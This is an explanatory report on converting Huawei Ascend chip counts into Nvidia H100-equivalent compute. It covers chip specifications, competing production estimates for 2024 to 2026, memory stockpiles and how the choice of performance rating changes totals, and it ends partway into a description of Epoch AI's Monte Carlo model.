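# Converting Huawei Ascend chip counts into Nvidia-equivalent compute

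## What an H100-equivalent is and why Ascend chips are converted into it

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing capacity equal, on a stated measure of performance, to one H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Analysts use the unit to compare different AI chips, and in particular to work out the total computing power of the Ascend chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. That total helps them judge how much AI China can train and run, and whether US restrictions on which Nvidia chips Chinese firms may buy are working.

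Chip counts are a poor measure of relative computing power because Ascend and Nvidia chips differ in performance, by an amount that depends on the models counted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, a little under a fifth of the 4.5 million chips Nvidia sold. For 2026, it expects 1.5 million Ascend chips and 5.9 million Nvidia chips, a ratio of roughly one to four. Converted into H100-equivalents, the 2026 totals are 880,000 and 23 million, or roughly one to twenty-six. The gap widens because the average Ascend chip in that estimate counts for about 0.6 of an H100 and the average Nvidia chip for almost four.

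### The formula

The conversion has the same form whatever the analyst measures:

**total H100e = the sum, over all chip types, of (number of chips × the chip's score ÷ the H100's score)**

The conversion factor is the chip's score divided by the H100's. Suppose a Chinese cloud company owns 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's main chip of 2025, and an analyst gives the 910C a factor of 0.8. The company then has 80,000 H100e. If it also owns 50,000 of the older Ascend 910Bs, at a factor of 0.3, those add 15,000, for a total of 95,000 H100e.

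The conversion multiplies the number of chips by a score for each chip, and both numbers are disputed. Modest disagreements about each can produce a large one about the total. For example, 130,000 chips at a score of 0.9 make 117,000 H100e, while 80,000 chips at 0.7 make 56,000. The disagreements can also cancel out. An analyst who counts 133,000 910Cs and scores each at 0.6 gets about 80,000 H100e, the same as one who counts 100,000 and scores each at 0.8, but this agreement means very little because they disagree about both the count and the score.

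Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, scores each chip by the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second on paper. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The H100 is the reference chip because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because "one H100" is easier to picture than 1,979 trillion operations per second. Using Nvidia's newer B300 instead would divide every total on this measure by about 2.3 and leave Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's unchanged. Using a different measure could change that share, because a chip can be strong on one measure and weak on another.

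The sum also assumes that weak chips add up to strong ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, relied on this assumption when he argued on a podcast that China already has enough computing power for frontier AI. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes him as saying, "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" If so, China could install four or ten times as many chips. The formula counts ten chips with a factor of 0.1 as exactly one H100e, but it omits the overhead of exchanging data between them over a network to do what the H100 does inside one package.

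Analysts publish these conversions for different purposes. Epoch AI wants to understand how computing power affects AI progress and society, and it applies the unit to whole countries and to single sites, such as the Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that its *Huawei Horinger* puts at 81,000 H100e. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up every chip within China's reach, about 2.8 million H100e, so that policymakers can judge how well export controls work. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire multiplies chip counts by total processing performance (the US export-rule measure, which weights operations per second by the length of the numbers involved) to argue against selling China better Nvidia chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis compares whole Huawei systems with Nvidia's,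 as in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, and looks for places where export controls could be effective.

### What the score measures

A die is one piece of silicon, while "chip" here means the finished package, which may hold several dies. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers from Huawei and the company SiliconFlow, reports that the 910C holds two identical compute dies and eight stacks of memory. Dies and chips are easy to confuse when counting hardware. Huawei's *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD*, the documentation for a cluster of 910Cs, describes each compute node as eight modules with two "Ascend AI Processors" apiece, which makes sixteen processors but eight chips. Multiplying the sixteen by a conversion factor meant for the whole package would double the node's estimated capacity.

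Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. This takes many simple multiplications and additions. A chip's peak throughput is the number of these operations it could perform each second if all its arithmetic units were always busy. Engineers measure it in trillions (teraFLOPS, or TFLOPS) or thousands of trillions (petaFLOPS, or PFLOPS) of operations per second. Real programs never reach the peak because the units sometimes have to wait for data.

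Manufacturers sometimes quote two peak speeds for a chip. The dense rating counts every multiplication in the matrix, while the sparse rating assumes that many of the entries are zero, in a pattern that the chip can recognise and so skip them, which usually doubles the figure. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) gives the example of AMD's MI300X chip, which AMD rates at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second dense and 2,615 trillion sparse. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* also lists 2,615 trillion for the MI300X, but as its dense rating for 8-bit numbers, so a figure is of little use unless it is labelled with both the number format and whether it is dense or sparse. Conversions into H100e normally use dense ratings for both chips, because comparing one chip's sparse rating with the other's dense rating would make the first look about twice as fast as it is.

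"16-bit" and "8-bit" describe how many binary digits a format uses to store each number. FP16 and BF16 use sixteen bits. FP8 and INT8 use eight, FP8 for floating-point numbers (which cover a wide range of sizes) and INT8 for whole numbers. FP4 uses four. Shorter formats are less precise, but they need less memory and simpler circuits, so a chip can process more numbers in the same time. Halving the length usually doubles the speed. The H100, for example, performs 989 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. Epoch AI relies on this pattern when it says that the choice of format rarely changes the ratio between two chips. One exception is the B300, whose FP4 rating is three times its FP8 rating. A chip also gains the higher speed only in formats its circuits support directly, and the 910C's circuits do not support FP8 or FP4.

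An AI chip has to move data as well as do arithmetic. It keeps a model's weights (the numbers set by training) in memory beside the compute die, and its memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can move between the two each second. The memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies and wiring the stack to the compute die through thousands of very short connections. HBM helps determine how fast each Ascend runs, and since the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024, it also limits how many Ascends Huawei can finish.

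How much bandwidth matters depends on the task. Training adjusts a model's weights by running huge amounts of data through it, typically on thousands of chips at once, and requires a lot of both arithmetic and data movement. Inference, the use of the finished model, has two stages. In prefill, the chip can process all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the user's prompt together. Each weight it fetches from memory is used in many multiplications, so arithmetic is usually the limit. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it has to read the weights again, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from the earlier text. It does very little arithmetic per byte, so bandwidth is usually the limit.

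Suppose a chip must read 80 gigabytes of weights for each token. With a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, it can read them 20 times a second, so it can generate at most 20 tokens per second for a single user. With 4 terabytes per second, it can generate at most 50. Faster arithmetic would not raise either limit. Operators can partly get around the limit by serving many users in one pass, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user, but the chip must still read each user's KV cache from memory.

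The two bandwidths in that example are those of the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, which Huawei builds on the same compute die. The two chips get almost the same score if it is based on operations per second. The choice of measure also affects aggregate figures. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations per second. Epoch based that finding on a new index that includes memory and the links between chips.

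### The chips

These comparisons often involve four Nvidia chips, with the H100 as the reference. The H200 has the same arithmetic ratings as the H100 but more and faster memory, and in December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of it to China. The H20 is a cut-down chip that Nvidia made for Chinese buyers after the US tightened its export rules in October 2023, and it sold there until April 2025. It has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic performance, so a ChinaTalk article converts roughly 1.5 million H20s into only 224,000 H100e. The same article calls the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference because of its high memory bandwidth, and cites it as an example of the unit's limitations. The B300 belongs to Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, and analysts tend to compare Huawei's current products with it.

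The 910B is the oldest of the four Huawei chips that matter here. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* dates it to 2022 and puts its arithmetic speed at about a third of an H100's. Huawei has never published specifications for the 910B chip itself, so sources disagree about its speed. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 295 trillion FP16 operations per second, while *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* uses 376 trillion and cites a third-party estimate of 400 trillion.

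The 910C followed in the first quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, although Zuo and colleagues describe it as Huawei's flagship of 2024. Xue and colleagues give a peak of 379 trillion FP16 operations per second for each die, or 758 trillion for the two-die package. SemiAnalysis gives 300 PFLOPS for a system of 384 910Cs, or about 781 trillion per chip. Huawei's engineers report that each chip processes 6,688 prompt tokens per second, or 4.45 tokens per second for every trillion INT8 operations per second of peak. This implies an INT8 peak of about 1,500 trillion, which they do not state outright. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with Ascend hardware, gives 128 gigabytes of memory and 3.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth for the two dies together.

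The 950 series is Huawei's 2026 generation of Ascend chips. Xu (2025) announced in the Huawei keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that both variants, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training, would deliver 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4. Xu described the 950PR's memory as Huawei's own low-cost HBM. Epoch AI suspects that it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper, lower-bandwidth memory that Chinese factories could already make in volume, and points out that the 950PR resembles one of Nvidia's workstation cards more than it does the B300.

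Huawei's 950PR and 950DT chips are less uniform than the speech suggests. Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a reference page that draws on Huawei's technical white paper, lists two versions of the 950PR and three of the 950DT, which differ in how many of the die's cores are active. Only the top 950DT exceeds 1 PFLOPS in FP8. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* give 58.8 PFLOPS in FP8 for 64 chips, or 919 TFLOPS each, and its *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* give 6.43 PFLOPS for eight, or 804 TFLOPS each. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) describes the first card with a 950PR, which also uses the smaller version of its chip, with 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4 and 112 gigabytes of memory. The fastest 950DT is almost 30 percent faster than the slowest, and it is unclear which version is meant when a production estimate lists only "950DTs".

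The table gives headline specifications per package, with throughput in trillions of dense operations per second. A dash means the chip has no native support for the format or the sources cited in that row give no figure. The H20's throughput is 15 percent of the H200's, according to ChinaTalk.

| Chip | FP16 | 8-bit | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Shipping from | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
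| Ascend 910B | 295–400 | – | – | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2022 | Xue and colleagues; *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*; Epoch AI |
| Ascend 910C | 758–781 | about 1,500 (INT8) | – | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 2025 | Xue and colleagues; SemiAnalysis; Zuo and colleagues; *SMC-AI*; Tom's Hardware |
| Ascend 950PR | 425 or 486 | 804 or 919 | 1,561 or 1,784 | 112 or 128 GB | 1.4 or 1.6 TB/s | 2026 | Lockwood |
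| Ascend 950DT | 425–547 | 804–1,034 | 1,560–2,007 | 96 or 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2026 | Lockwood; Huawei; Huawei |
| Nvidia H20 | about 148 | about 297 | – | – | – | after October 2023 | ChinaTalk |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 2022 | SemiAnalysis; Epoch AI |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 2024 | SemiAnalysis; ChinaTalk |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 268 GB | 8 TB/s | 2025 | SemiAnalysis; McGuire |

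In the table, Huawei's newer chips perform fewer operations per second than the 910C. McGuire reads this as a possible sign that Chinese factories are struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Epoch AI offers a related explanation. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Huawei shrank the two compute dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

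The strongest version of the Ascend 950DT has 0.52 times the H100's 8-bit throughput but 1.19 times its memory bandwidth. A shipment of 100,000 of these chips therefore counts as 52,000 H100e by throughput and 119,000 by memory bandwidth.

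## How many Ascend chips there are

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so every count is an outsider's estimate. Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to more than 800,000, partly because analysts disagree about Huawei's output and partly because they count different things under the same name.

### The estimates for 2024 and 2025

Most estimates of the number of 910Bs for 2024 are between about 400,000 and 450,000. Epoch AI reports in the methodology of its chip-sales database that the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted about 400,000, while SemiAnalysis and the brokerage Bernstein both estimated 450,000. The Financial Times gave 200,000, which Epoch calls a notable outlier. Only SemiAnalysis estimated the first small batch of 910Cs, at about 50,000. Epoch uses 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the year's total at 507,000 in *Huawei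 Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article.

In 2025 Huawei moved production from the 910B to the 910C, and analysts disagree about how many of each it made. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 chips, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Bernstein estimated 700,000, split evenly between the two. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs, in a story that also ran in Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Epoch settled on 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. It gave more weight to SemiAnalysis because the firm had published far more detail than the analysts whose figures Epoch knew only from press reports. The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei cards shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. This supports the higher estimates if IDC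 counts a two-die 910C as one card.

The US Commerce Department's figure is about a quarter of that. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Swarajya quotes him as putting "production capacity" for the year "at or below 200,000". Epoch suggests that he may have meant only chips made entirely in China. The phrase "production capacity" is consistent with that reading, because Huawei was then assembling many of its chips from stockpiled foreign parts. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a teardown in which the analysis firm TechInsights found TSMC dies and Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the 910C. But Kessler's sentence doesn't state that restriction, so Epoch's explanation remains a guess.

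Huawei's revenue allows a rough check. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts the company's 2025 AI-chip revenue at $7.5 billion. If Huawei sold 200,000 chips, that would be $37,500 each, almost as much as the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's much faster B300. If it sold 800,000, that would be about $9,400 each, a little above the $8,510 that Epoch calculates for the Siyuan 590, a weaker chip from Huawei's Chinese rival Cambricon. So a total of 200,000 is hard to believe. A total of 400,000, at about $18,750 each, is harder to rule out, especially if the revenue includes servers as well as chips.

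### From wafer to working chip

A chip begins as one of many dies that a factory prints on a silicon wafer. Some dies contain defects, and the share that work is the yield. If defects fall at random, then

**yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)**

Epoch AI illustrates the effect of die size with Huawei's Kirin phone chip, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of Kirin dies work, the same defect density would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same formula, about 18 percent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, and about 35 percent of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. Roughly 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce more than three times as many working dies. The 70 percent is only an assumption, but the example shows that counting wafers is a poor way to count chips,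 because a moderate error in the defect density causes a large error in the number of working dies.

The next step is packaging, which joins the dies to their memory. A 910B has one compute die and a 910C has two, so mistaking dies for chips doubles the count of 910Cs but leaves the count of 910Bs unchanged. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei would raise output to as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. They also said Huawei planned 600,000 910Cs, which need 1.2 million dies, and 100,000 units of a new four-die chip, which need the other 400,000. The 1.6 million dies would therefore make 700,000 chips. The sources' totals include dies Huawei already had in inventory, so SMIC would have to make fewer than 1.6 million new ones.

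Some of the 2025 estimates look more alike in dies than in chips. Bloomberg's sources gave a figure of up to 1 million dies for that year, and Bernstein's 350,000 chips of each type would need 1.05 million. The two estimates could easily describe the same output, although Bloomberg's is known for a figure of 300,000 chips and Bernstein's for 700,000. SemiAnalysis's estimate is only 15 percent above Bernstein's in chips but almost 40 percent above it in dies, because many more of its chips are 910Cs. In the table, the die count in the Gulf News row is Bloomberg's own, and the others are calculated from the chip counts.

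| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 or fewer | – |
| Gulf News (Bloomberg) | – | about 300,000 | – | up to 1,000,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1,458,000 |
| The Decoder (IDC) | – | – | about 812,000 | – |

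Epoch assumes a separate yield of 80 percent for packaging. A million good 910C dies are enough for 500,000 packaging attempts, of which 400,000 would succeed. Each failure can waste two working dies and eight stacks of memory, so packaging losses matter even when dies are plentiful.

Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become packaged Ascend chips, compared with about three months for similar wafers at TSMC. If so, a wafer that SMIC starts in May yields finished chips the following January, and factory capacity that opened in the summer of 2026 could not have added to that year's output.

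The number of chips finished also differs from the number sold. Cambricon, unlike Huawei, publishes both numbers. In 2025 it produced 127,673 units and sold 117,436, or 8 percent fewer. Huawei's gap could be larger because it is one of its own customers. According to Gulf News, Huawei told buyers that it could sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, and it reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. Counting only sales to outsiders would miss about a third of these chips. To measure the computing power in use, one would also have to subtract the chips still waiting for a data centre. Epoch generally tries to count delivered chips, whether or not they are in use.

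### The stockpiles behind the chips

Analysts can avoid some of these problems by starting from the parts. Each chip needs both dies and memory, so the scarcer part sets the limit:

**finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)**

Huawei entered 2025 with large stocks of both. Patel and colleagues report that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. Huawei ordered them through a shell company. Patel and colleagues' estimate of Ascend output in 2024 and 2025 would require about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million with Epoch's packaging losses. TSMC's dies alone could therefore have supplied every Ascend made in those two years, although Patel and colleagues think SMIC made some of the dies. Epoch's reading of the Commerce figure is thus arithmetically possible, since Huawei could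 have finished 800,000 chips in a year when its Chinese suppliers could support only 200,000.

Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by the middle of 2026 but did not expect a shortage of dies. They estimated SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and thought less than half of that would be more than enough for the Ascends. They thought memory limited production. China had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in December 2024, between the announcement of the US restrictions and the day they took full effect. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

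Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million stacks and estimates how many were left at the start of 2026. It assumes that 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910B chips with four stacks each and about 610,000 910C chips with eight each. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but making them used 7.6 million if one package in five fails. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for another 280,000 910C chips at the same failure rate.

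The result depends heavily on the share of stacks Huawei is assumed to have received. Huawei had already used most of its original stock, so a small change in the size of that stock greatly changes what remains. If the share were 70 percent instead of 80, the remainder would support about 150,000 chips. At 90 percent, it would support about 410,000.

### Two different figures from SemiAnalysis

Epoch and McGuire both cite SemiAnalysis for Huawei's 2025 output but give very different figures. Epoch gives about 805,000 chips. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, says SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies that year but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a shortage of HBM.

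Patel and colleagues' figure for 2025 is 805,000. They also forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. That range is close to McGuire's, and they too attribute it to a shortage of HBM. McGuire most likely applied their 2026 forecast to 2025. He is very unlikely to have been reporting their view of 2025, because they call the 200,000 figure for that year "significantly off the mark".

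His figure of 1.5 million dies is indeed for 2025. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs that year. They seem to have been counting dies, although they use the names of the finished chips. Elsewhere in the article they estimate that, with unlimited memory, Huawei could have finished 1.175 million Ascends in 2025, which would make no sense if SMIC alone accounted for 1.5 million finished chips.

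The mistake affects how McGuire describes his scenarios. His median case has Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, and his aggressive case has 800,000, which he calls double the highest public estimates. SemiAnalysis had published a figure of almost exactly 800,000 three months earlier as its ordinary estimate, so his aggressive case describes 2025 better. It is still somewhat generous to Huawei, because he assumes that all 800,000 chips were 910Cs.

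### The estimate of 1.5 million for 2026

For 2026, Epoch AI adds up the chips that each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Units | Memory | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | Huawei's reported plans |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | Calculation of the remaining stock |
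| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | Model of Chinese memory production |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | Revenue of two suspected distributors |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | |

Half of the total is therefore planned production. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported the figure of 750,000 in March, attributing it to two insiders. Customers had received samples in January, mass production was to begin in April, and full-scale shipments were due in the second half of the year. Epoch checked whether the plan was feasible and concluded that CXMT was already making enough of the slower memory for hundreds of thousands of 950PRs. This doesn't establish whether SMIC could make the dies on time.

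The 430,000 910Cs include the 280,000 that the leftover stockpile could support. Epoch gets the other 150,000 by assuming that Huawei put smuggled memory into some of its 2025 chips and so saved part of the stockpile for 2026. It assigns the old stacks to the 910C because they hold 16 gigabytes each, while the smaller version of the 950DT needs four 24-gigabyte stacks of much faster memory.

The estimate of 240,000 950DTs depends on how quickly CXMT can expand. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT would raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026, and assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of the output. It also assumes that CXMT reaches the 30,000 rate only in December, and that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend. Without these two assumptions about timing, Epoch would estimate that Chinese memory could support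 almost a million 950DTs in 2026, four times as many. The assumptions are sensible for a factory that is still expanding, but they change the total more than any other part of the calculation.

The last 80,000 are the most speculative. Epoch treats unusually high revenue at two Samsung memory distributors, which analysts suspect of smuggling, as sales of restricted HBM and converts it into gigabytes at $15 each. At that price, the memory in 80,000 950DTs costs only about $115 million, so a few good months in the distributors' legitimate business could account for the extra revenue. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed. Epoch describes the smuggling figure as a scenario.

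### How the 2026 estimate compares with others

Patel and colleagues were much more pessimistic about 2026, predicting that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends, and fewer than in 2025. Epoch's 2026 total is almost twice its 2025 figure, but the two forecasts are closer if the 950PR is excluded. Epoch's 2026 estimate is then 750,000 chips, slightly fewer than its 800,000 for 2025. Its estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is also close to SemiAnalysis's 250,000 to 300,000, although a 950DT needs half as many stacks as a 910C.

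The 950PR accounts for most of the difference. Patel and colleagues considered that Huawei might turn to slower memory, but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Huawei did use slower memory in the 950PR, which is meant for prefill. Those 750,000 chips explain how the number of Ascends could double while HBM remained scarce, though whether they should count in full is a question about the conversion factor.

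Epoch notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because half of Epoch's total also comes from Huawei's plans, which can change a lot within months. In September 2025, Bloomberg's sources expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 four-die chips for 2026. By March 2026, Huawei was planning to ship more 950PRs than those two figures combined.

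Other forecasts are both higher and lower. McGuire assumes a million chips in his median case and 2 million in his aggressive one. DIGITIMES expects all Chinese companies together to ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators, with Huawei taking more than half, or at least 1.06 million. Its definition of "high-end" must be fairly narrow, because it gives the total as a 136 percent increase, which implies only about 900,000 for all Chinese companies in 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million. The DIGITIMES forecast could be compatible with Epoch's if it leaves out some of the chips that Epoch includes. Feith (2026) cites a range of 62,000 to 160,000 from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, but this is already converted to B300-equivalents.

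The highest estimates were that Huawei's capacity to make 910Cs would rise to "a few million" in 2026. The House Select Committee on China cites reporting that these estimates factored into the US decision to allow H200 sales to China. Even 2 million 910Cs would need 16 million stacks of HBM, more than the stockpile China had built up by the end of 2024. SMIC might have been able to make the dies, but Huawei had no known source for that much memory.

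Huawei's expected revenue implies a somewhat lower total than Epoch's. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on orders already received. At the 2025 average of $9,400 per chip, that would buy about 1.3 million chips. But the average price may have changed. Tom's Hardware also reports that strong demand had raised the price of the 950PR by about 20 percent, while the chip's cheaper memory could make it less expensive than a 910C before that increase.

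The news of autumn 2026 is mostly about demand and schedules. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply could not keep up. A shortage of buyers is therefore an unlikely reason for missing the 1.5 million, but the admission is little evidence of how many chips Huawei could make. Huawei's Eric Xu has said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). In 2025, Nvidia was still far ahead, with about 2.2 million cards to Huawei's 812,000. But Nvidia's chief executive had since said that its share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, so Huawei could have overtaken it without making more chips.

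The launch of the 960DT, the successor to the 950DT, could directly affect the 2026 count. Huawei plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie notes that this is three quarters earlier than Huawei had planned. If SMIC's wafers still take eight months to become packaged chips, SMIC must have started on the 960DT by about July 2026, and some of the wafers it processed that year will become 2027 chips, while Epoch expects Huawei to be finishing 320,000 950DTs.

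## Converting by peak operations per second

The most common way to convert Ascend chips into H100-equivalents is the one that Epoch AI uses for its chip sales dataset and that ChinaTalk adopted for its count of China's chips. It compares peak throughput, in three steps:

1. Find the chip's highest dense rating for 8-bit numbers, whether FP8 or INT8.
2. Divide it by the H100's dense 8-bit rating, 1,979 trillion operations per second.
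3. Multiply the result by the number of chips.

Epoch chose 8-bit formats because it understands AI companies now use them widely for inference and the major labs also train with them. The most commonly quoted rating for the Ascend 910B is 320 trillion FP16 operations per second, which means 640 trillion in INT8. Dividing that by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives a factor of 0.32, so the 200,000 910Bs that Epoch counts for 2025 come to about 65,000 H100e.

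The arithmetic is easy, but an analyst has to decide which published rating to use for the 910B, and the highest is 43 percent above the lowest.

### Why published ratings differ

Much of the spread exists because "910B" is the name of several products. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, went through technical documents for the chips and for more than 20 servers that use them. It found at least four versions of the 910B, which differ in their clock speed and in how many of their cores are active. Both affect the peak:

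**peak operations per second = operations per core per clock cycle × active cores × clock speed**

CSET calculates that each core performs 8,704 FP16 operations per cycle. With 20 cores running at 1.8 billion cycles per second, the 910B3 reaches 313 trillion operations per second. The slowest version, the 910B4, is rated at 280 trillion, and the fastest, the 910B1, has 25 cores and is rated at 400 trillion. Epoch AI uses the same range. Someone who knows which version a data centre uses can therefore estimate the conversion factor fairly precisely, but estimating Huawei's total output requires guessing the mix of versions. The average is probably some way below 400 trillion, because CSET believes Huawei later cut the 910B1 from 25 active cores to 24.

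The popular figure of 320 trillion operations per second may be the 910B3's 313 trillion rounded up, but it is also the rating of the fastest version of the original Ascend 910, from 2019. The two generations are easy to confuse because Huawei called one version of the original chip the "910 B", with a space.

Huawei also changed which units it counts toward peak performance. Each core has a matrix unit, which performs most AI computation, and one or two vector units for simpler operations on lists of numbers. Huawei counted only the matrix units in the original chip's figure of 320 trillion operations per second, but it counted both kinds for the 910B. According to CSET, counting both would have given the original chip 340 trillion. The change therefore raises the figure by about 6 percent, much less than the difference between the fastest and slowest 910Bs.

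Published FP16 ratings for the 910C range from 752 to 800 trillion operations per second. Tom's Hardware gives the top figure and describes it as "around the same as an Nvidia H100", although it is 19 percent lower than the H100's rating. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit rating for the 910C, so it assumes the chip is about twice as fast in INT8 as in FP16 and uses a range of 1,500 to 1,600 trillion.

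Chips can usually perform twice as many operations per second in INT8 as in FP16, but this can't be assumed for every Chinese chip. Epoch's sources for Cambricon's Siyuan 590 give 345 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 512 trillion in INT8, about 1.5 times as many.

Huawei's own prefill tests provide a check on the 910C's peak ratings. Zuo and colleagues report two sets of results, and after allowing for rounding, both fit only an INT8 peak between 1,502 and 1,505 trillion operations per second. That range includes twice 752 trillion, the lowest of the published FP16 ratings. The INT8 peak is therefore double the FP16 peak, and 752 trillion looks like the right FP16 rating.

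The core counts also support the lower figure. Zuo and colleagues describe a die with 24 matrix cores, and by CSET's formula two such dies at 1.8 billion cycles per second would reach 752 trillion operations per second. Two of the 25-core 910B1 dies would reach 800 trillion. CSET reports that early documents for the 910C listed 50 cores and that Huawei later reduced the number, so the 800 trillion figure may describe a design that Huawei never shipped in volume.

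The table shows the conversion factor for each rating. Throughput is in trillions of dense operations per second, and the 8-bit rate is set at twice the FP16 rate.

| Chip | FP16 rating | 8-bit rate | Conversion factor | Source of the FP16 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B4 | 280 | 560 | 0.28 | CSET |
| Ascend 910B3 | 313 | 626 | 0.32 | CSET |
| Ascend 910B, version not given | 376 | 752 | 0.38 | Epoch AI |
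| Ascend 910B1 | 400 | 800 | 0.40 | CSET |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 1,504 | 0.76 | Epoch AI |
| Ascend 910C | 758 | 1,516 | 0.77 | Xue and colleagues |
| Ascend 910C | 780 | 1,560 | 0.79 | SemiAnalysis |
| Ascend 910C | 800 | 1,600 | 0.81 | Tom's Hardware |

The choice of rating matters much more for the 910B than for the 910C. For 600,000 910Cs, the lowest rating gives 456,000 H100e and the highest gives 485,000, a difference of 6 percent.

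### Epoch's totals for 2024 and 2025

Epoch uses a Monte Carlo model because the ratings of the two chips and the number of each that Huawei made are uncertain. The model draws a random value for each of these inputs from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median of the results is the estimate, and the middle 90 percent form the interval.

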